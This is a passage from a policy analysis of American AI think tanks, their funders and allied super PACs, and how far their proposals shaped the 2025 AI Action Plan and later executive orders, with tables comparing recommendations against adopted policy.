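Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would protect both companies from smaller rivals. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies most, and that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon said it didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk, but a 2022 document had invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks and had also welcomed a range of views.

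The Washington Examiner made a related charge in April 2026 about Ben Buchanan, who helped design President Biden's limits on chip exports. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University center that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic later lobbied to keep the limits. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The first limits came in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, so he is unlikely to have designed them to enrich its investors.

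In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits from it personally, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Coefficient Giving has funded researchers who want licensing, and it also funds FAI, whose writers oppose licensing. This is evidence against the view that its grants simply buy agreement. Critics who treat Buchanan's funding as suspicious would, to be consistent, have to be equally suspicious of Hammond's, since he supports tight chip controls and works at FAI, which takes money from both Coefficient and Anthropic.

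### Super PACs and the Innovation Council

Election groups can spend a think tank's yearly budget in a few months. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by a16z's Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent more than $22 million by June 2026, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. That is more than FAI's 2025 revenue and about three times ITIF's. Public First, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helped start, backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. It had spent more than $13 million.

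Cato and AEI each take in more than $70 million a year, but they cover many issues, from taxes to foreign policy, so each probably spends much less on AI than Leading the Future does.

*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes how the super PAC Leading the Future wants a federal framework that overrides state AI laws. R Street and the Abundance Institute also want this. Leading the Future shares some funding sources with FAI, which a16z and OpenAI both support. Unlike a super PAC, FAI doesn't have to disclose its donors, so it is harder to find out who paid for a think tank's Senate testimony than who paid for an attack ad.

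The Innovation Council has disclosed even less. Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it on March 30, promising to spend $100 million to support President Trump's AI agenda. The White House was reportedly unhappy that Leading the Future also supported Democrats.

Almost three months later, Transformer found no record of the council spending anything on federal elections. In late April, one of its officers had filed papers to dissolve it, then withdrawn them 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a PAC with the same name. A video the council had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were still accurate and that its plans had never depended on that PAC.

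The council is a 501(c)(4), so it never has to name its donors publicly, and it doesn't have to disclose how much of the $100 million it raised until its annual tax filing.

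## How much they have influenced policy since 2024

Think tanks have to persuade donors that their work changes policy, so their own accounts of it tend to be generous. A claim of influence is convincing if it passes four tests:

- The idea came first. The think tank published it before officials or legislators took it up.
- The text matches. The final policy contains the specific proposal, and not only the same general aim.
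- The authors had access. They worked in government, helped with the drafting or at least reached someone who did.
- The result would have differed without them.

The last test matters most because a think tank that publishes a popular idea early and knows the right people will pass the other three even if the government would have acted anyway. Nobody can run that test directly, so the best substitute is to look at how proposals fared when companies and officials did not already want them.

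### The AI Action Plan and five submissions

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 suits these tests because the White House asked for advice beforehand and published the responses. Five of the eight think tanks replied in March. Chilson and Smith replied for the Abundance Institute, Thierer for the R Street Institute, Omaar (2025) for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, and Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation in *Developing an AI Action Plan*. The Institute for Progress (2025) sent a list of recommendations.

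The think tanks were competing with many other commenters. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, posted 10,068 of them. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) introduced a tool that the Institute for Progress (IFP) built to sort through the recommendations. With that many comments, almost any sensible passage in the plan will match at least one of them.

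President Trump had already chosen the general direction. His January 23, 2025 order called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In 2020, his first administration told agencies to "avoid a precautionary approach" to AI, as Thierer points out in his comment. Thierer had been attacking the precautionary principle since 2014, so he may have had some influence on that guidance. But in 2025 he was largely asking officials to return to their own policy.

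The table compares 20 of the five groups' recommendations with the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). A dash marks missing information.

| Recommendation | Think tanks | In the plan | Companies or safety groups that also wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions from environmental review for data centers | FAI, IFP | Adopted | Anthropic |
| National security testing of frontier models | FAI, IFP | Adopted | Anthropic, AI safety groups |
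| Support for open-weight models | FAI, IFP, ITIF, R Street | Adopted | Meta, a16z |
| Review of federal rules that hinder AI | FAI, R Street | Adopted | – |
| Automated labs and focused research organizations | FAI | Adopted | – |
| Promotion of American AI exports | ITIF | Adopted | OpenAI |
| Study of location checks for exported chips | FAI | Adopted | AI safety groups |
| Special compute zones | FAI, IFP | Partly: federal land, but no duty to protect models from theft | OpenAI |
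| Large federal program on interpretability | IFP | Partly: a defense research program with no stated budget | AI safety groups |
| Pilot high-security data center | IFP | Partly: technical standards only | – |
| Export controls further up the chip supply chain | ITIF | Partly: parts for chipmaking machines | – |
| One sandbox across federal agencies | Abundance | Partly: separate ones at agencies such as the FDA | – |
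| Less federal money for states with restrictive AI laws | Abundance | Partly: AI-related discretionary funds | – |
| Law overriding state AI rules, or a moratorium | Abundance, R Street | Absent | OpenAI, Google, a16z |
| Right-to-compute law | Abundance | Absent | – |
| Narrower export controls | R Street | Absent; the plan adds controls | Nvidia |
| Easier visas and green cards for AI researchers | IFP | Absent | – |
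| Mandatory disclosures by frontier developers | FAI | Absent | AI safety groups |
| Legal protection for training on copyrighted works | FAI, R Street | Absent | OpenAI, Google |
| National Data Foundation to pay for datasets | ITIF | Absent | – |

Seven of the 20 recommendations got in, six got in partly and seven did not. These counts depend on which recommendations one picks, but the think tanks fairly clearly did well on construction, research and testing, and badly on anything that conflicted with the administration's politics.

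Immigration is the best example. IFP made 12 recommendations for attracting AI researchers, such as letting them renew visas inside the United States. The plan includes none of them, even though most needed no new law and IFP's ideas on permits and testing did well.

The plan also did not endorse a general override of state AI laws. Released three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, it said Washington should not "interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", but it proposed limiting funding for states with burdensome ones.

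Focused research organizations may be the strongest example of influence. These independent teams spend a few years building one scientific tool or dataset that a university lab or a company would have little reason to build. Hammond asked for them, the plan directed agencies to support them with long-term agreements, and AI companies had no obvious reason to lobby for them. But other science policy groups had promoted the idea since 2020, so FAI deserves only part of the credit.

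The plan also included provisions that IFP, ITIF and R Street had not asked for. Under the plan, the government was to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", and to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* criticizes such provisions for giving agencies broad discretion over politically sensitive questions and departing from a pure free-market approach.

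### Dean Ball and the open-weight section

Ball had more access than any commenter, because he joined the White House a month after the comment deadline and wrote most of the plan's first draft. Thierer's comment cites two of Ball's articles. One, written with Keegan McBride in November 2024, argued that the United States must win the global race in open-source AI. The plan later took much the same position, stating that America needs "leading open models founded on American values".

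It's less clear that the AI Action Plan's policy on open models would have differed without Ball. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan, Hammond praises it for reversing the Biden administration's "hostility" to open models. Yet Thierer had written four months earlier that the Biden administration supported them too. Thierer was closer to the truth, since Biden's Commerce Department had recommended in 2024 against restricting open weights at that stage. Ball probably made the plan's section on open models stronger and more specific, but the policy changed little.

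### Results after one year

Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) explain in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the Action Plan listed policies for agencies to consider but did not bind them. Getting a recommendation into it was therefore only a partial victory for a think tank. President Trump signed three orders on the day of the plan's release, and the two on data center permits and AI exports gave the think tanks' proposals more force.

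A year later, most of the plan's 103 recommendations had made some progress, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that several had become working programs. But the Wilson Center found that results in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports were still incomplete. Some of the closest matches between the think tanks' proposals and the plan were in those areas, so the think tanks have influenced written policy more than what gets built or sold.

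Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, write that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan and added to uncertainty in the market.

The Abundance Institute's submission fits Trump's executive order of December 2025 much better than it fits the plan. In it, Chilson and Smith asked for an executive order against the state "patchwork", a bill to preempt state laws, and limits on broadband grants to states with restrictive laws. They also wanted the attorney general to support a private lawsuit against such a law. The plan left these ideas out, but the order contained a version of the first three, and in 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado.

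The grant condition may not have come from Chilson and Smith. Three months after they proposed one, Senator Cruz put one in the Senate's moratorium. Officials could have taken the idea from them, from Cruz, or from the companies that wanted the same result.

### FAI's claims of impact

The Foundation for American Innovation makes more detailed claims about its influence than the other groups do, which makes its claims easier to check. In its letter for the second quarter of 2026, it says that Trump's June order on voluntary model testing "reflects the case Dean has made" for voluntary agreements instead of an "FDA for AI".

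Ball himself, however, said, "I continue to think this EO is a mistake" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). He thought it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he objected to the government classifying its tests. He suspected that officials wanted to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

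FAI's claim still has some basis. Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed a short voluntary review before release, and Frazier co-wrote a Lawfare article that describes the order's version as similar. Ball objected to secret criteria and an official category of covered models, which a later administration could easily make compulsory, but he did not object to voluntary testing itself. Later in June, however, he argued that the program had already become an involuntary approval system, according to SmarterX. FAI's letter credits him with the order without mentioning that he opposed it.

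FAI could also have claimed success if the order had been stricter, because one of its writers wanted voluntary testing and another, Hammond, wanted compulsory reporting. In March 2025, Hammond had asked the government to require disclosures from companies developing the most capable models. That July, he wrote that labs' ability to omit or delay relevant information "shouldn't even be an option".

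FAI's other claims vary in strength:

| FAI's claim | Did the idea come first? | Does the text match? | Would the result have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI deliver what Ball urged | No; the first two labs signed in 2024 | Yes | Probably not |
| The Justice Department's case against Colorado follows Ball's argument | Unclear; Chilson and Smith proposed such a case in March 2025 | Yes | Unclear; xAI had its own reasons to sue |
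| The Great American AI Act is structured like "Be It Enacted" | Partly; Chilson and Smith had suggested a similar trade | Partly; the draft adds audits and ends its federal duties after three years | Possibly in its structure |
| Tennessee and New Jersey adopted much of FAI's permitting dashboard | Yes, by FAI's account | Closely, by FAI's account | Probably |
| FAI helped win $1 billion for an Energy Department loan program | The program already existed | – | Possibly |

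The claim about the Great American AI Act is stronger than it may look. Chilson and Smith had suggested, in one sentence, a "safe harbor" that would free developers from other state and federal rules if they followed light-touch practices. Ball wrote a whole statute, which legislators can use much more easily, even if the idea isn't new.

The loan program is a good test of influence because the bill's text changed during the debate. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the original House bill would have effectively defunded the program, but the final law gave it $1 billion. FAI led a public letter defending the program. It says only that it "helped", which is fair because energy companies that wanted the loans were also lobbying.

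The permitting dashboards are probably FAI's clearest success. Few people had strong opinions about them, and FAI offered a finished design to officials who lacked one.

### Companies, officials and China

Company lobbying explains some of the plan, though less than critics suggest. Chilson and Smith's comment and Thierer's cite the same paper by the venture capital firm a16z in favor of federal preemption. But Thierer had proposed his moratorium about eight months before that paper appeared, and the plan left out preemption. OpenAI and Google also failed to get protection for training on copyrighted works. Companies did better on less contentious subjects. For example, Google wanted the administration to fight restrictive foreign AI rules, and the plan directed American diplomats to do so.

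The plan adopted the parts of the think tanks' proposals that companies liked, but not the new duties that two of the proposals would have put on AI developers at the companies' expense. It offered federal land and faster permits without the security rules that IFP wanted in return, and it left out FAI's mandatory disclosures. These two cases don't prove that lobbying was responsible, since many officials had their own reasons for disliking such duties.

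Officials also had their own views. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, told reporters that "in order to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Someone who believes this would have reason to favor faster construction, lighter rules and more exports without a think tank's influence. Competition with China pushed nearly everyone who wrote to the White House in the same direction. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which wants binding safety rules, opened its comment by mentioning AI's "vast potential".

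In 2026 events outweighed the influence of both the officials and the think tanks. The main new fact was what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer systems. Mowshowitz writes that observers believed for several days that Sacks, Elon Musk and others had stopped the June order, but Trump signed it. Ball called it a "significant loss" for Sacks's side, and Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* said it had "crushed the dreams of regulation opponents". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced two Anthropic models off the market despite the think tanks' objections.

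In 2025 the think tanks argued for light regulation to an administration that already wanted it, and they got much of what they asked for. In 2026 they made the same arguments to a more worried administration, which restricted models despite them. The comparison between the two years is the closest thing to a real test of whether the think tanks make a difference. They seem to be good at supplying details and staff to officials who agree with them, but much less able to change officials' minds.

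### Opposition from the populist right

The free-market groups' most damaging opponents have often been other conservatives. Besides Senator Blackburn and the Heritage Foundation, the moratorium's opponents included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that studies marriage and children.

Thierer thinks internet policy in the 1990s shows how much a country gains when it lets companies build first. Many social conservatives think the same policy let social media companies harm children for two decades before anyone could stop them, and they don't want to repeat it with chatbots. More evidence about the number of state bills won't settle this dispute, because they disagree about whether the 1990s policy was a success.

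Support for the moratorium was thin even in the House. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the budget bill, then said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by a single vote, so a no from her would have defeated it.

Populists have also changed what the free-market side asks for. Ball's draft statute required developers to explain how they adjust their models for children, and Trump's December order exempted state child safety laws from its proposed override. But the two camps still disagree sharply on liability. When Blackburn offered her own federal bill, FAI published "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster" by Blaine Dillingham and Hammond.

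### Public opinion and the midterms

Most Americans don't share the think tanks' optimism. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more negative than positive views in every one.

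The polls don't show that voters want licensing or any other particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may worry about jobs, children using chatbots or a nearby data center. People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. The polls do make it risky for legislators to be seen removing safeguards, which helps explain why the think tanks have done better with permits and research programs than with preemption. Few voters follow permits or research programs, while opponents can describe a ban on state AI laws in one sentence.

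The Democrats' victory in November 2026 made preemption harder to pass, but its prospects were already getting worse. The Senate draft reported in September paired preemption with a power to block unsafe models, and by early December the main frontier bills had dropped it. Mythos and the summer's dispute over Anthropic's models probably contributed as much to this decline as the election did.

The election will affect access more directly. Committee chairs choose most hearing witnesses and decide which bills get a vote. Thierer testified before Republican-led House committees in March 2024, May 2025 and September 2025, but from January many chairs will be Democrats. ITIF and IFP, which want public spending as well as lighter rules, have more to offer Democratic chairs than Cato or R Street do. FAI will lose less influence than its conservative reputation suggests, because much of that influence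 has come through the executive branch, which Trump will control until January 2029.
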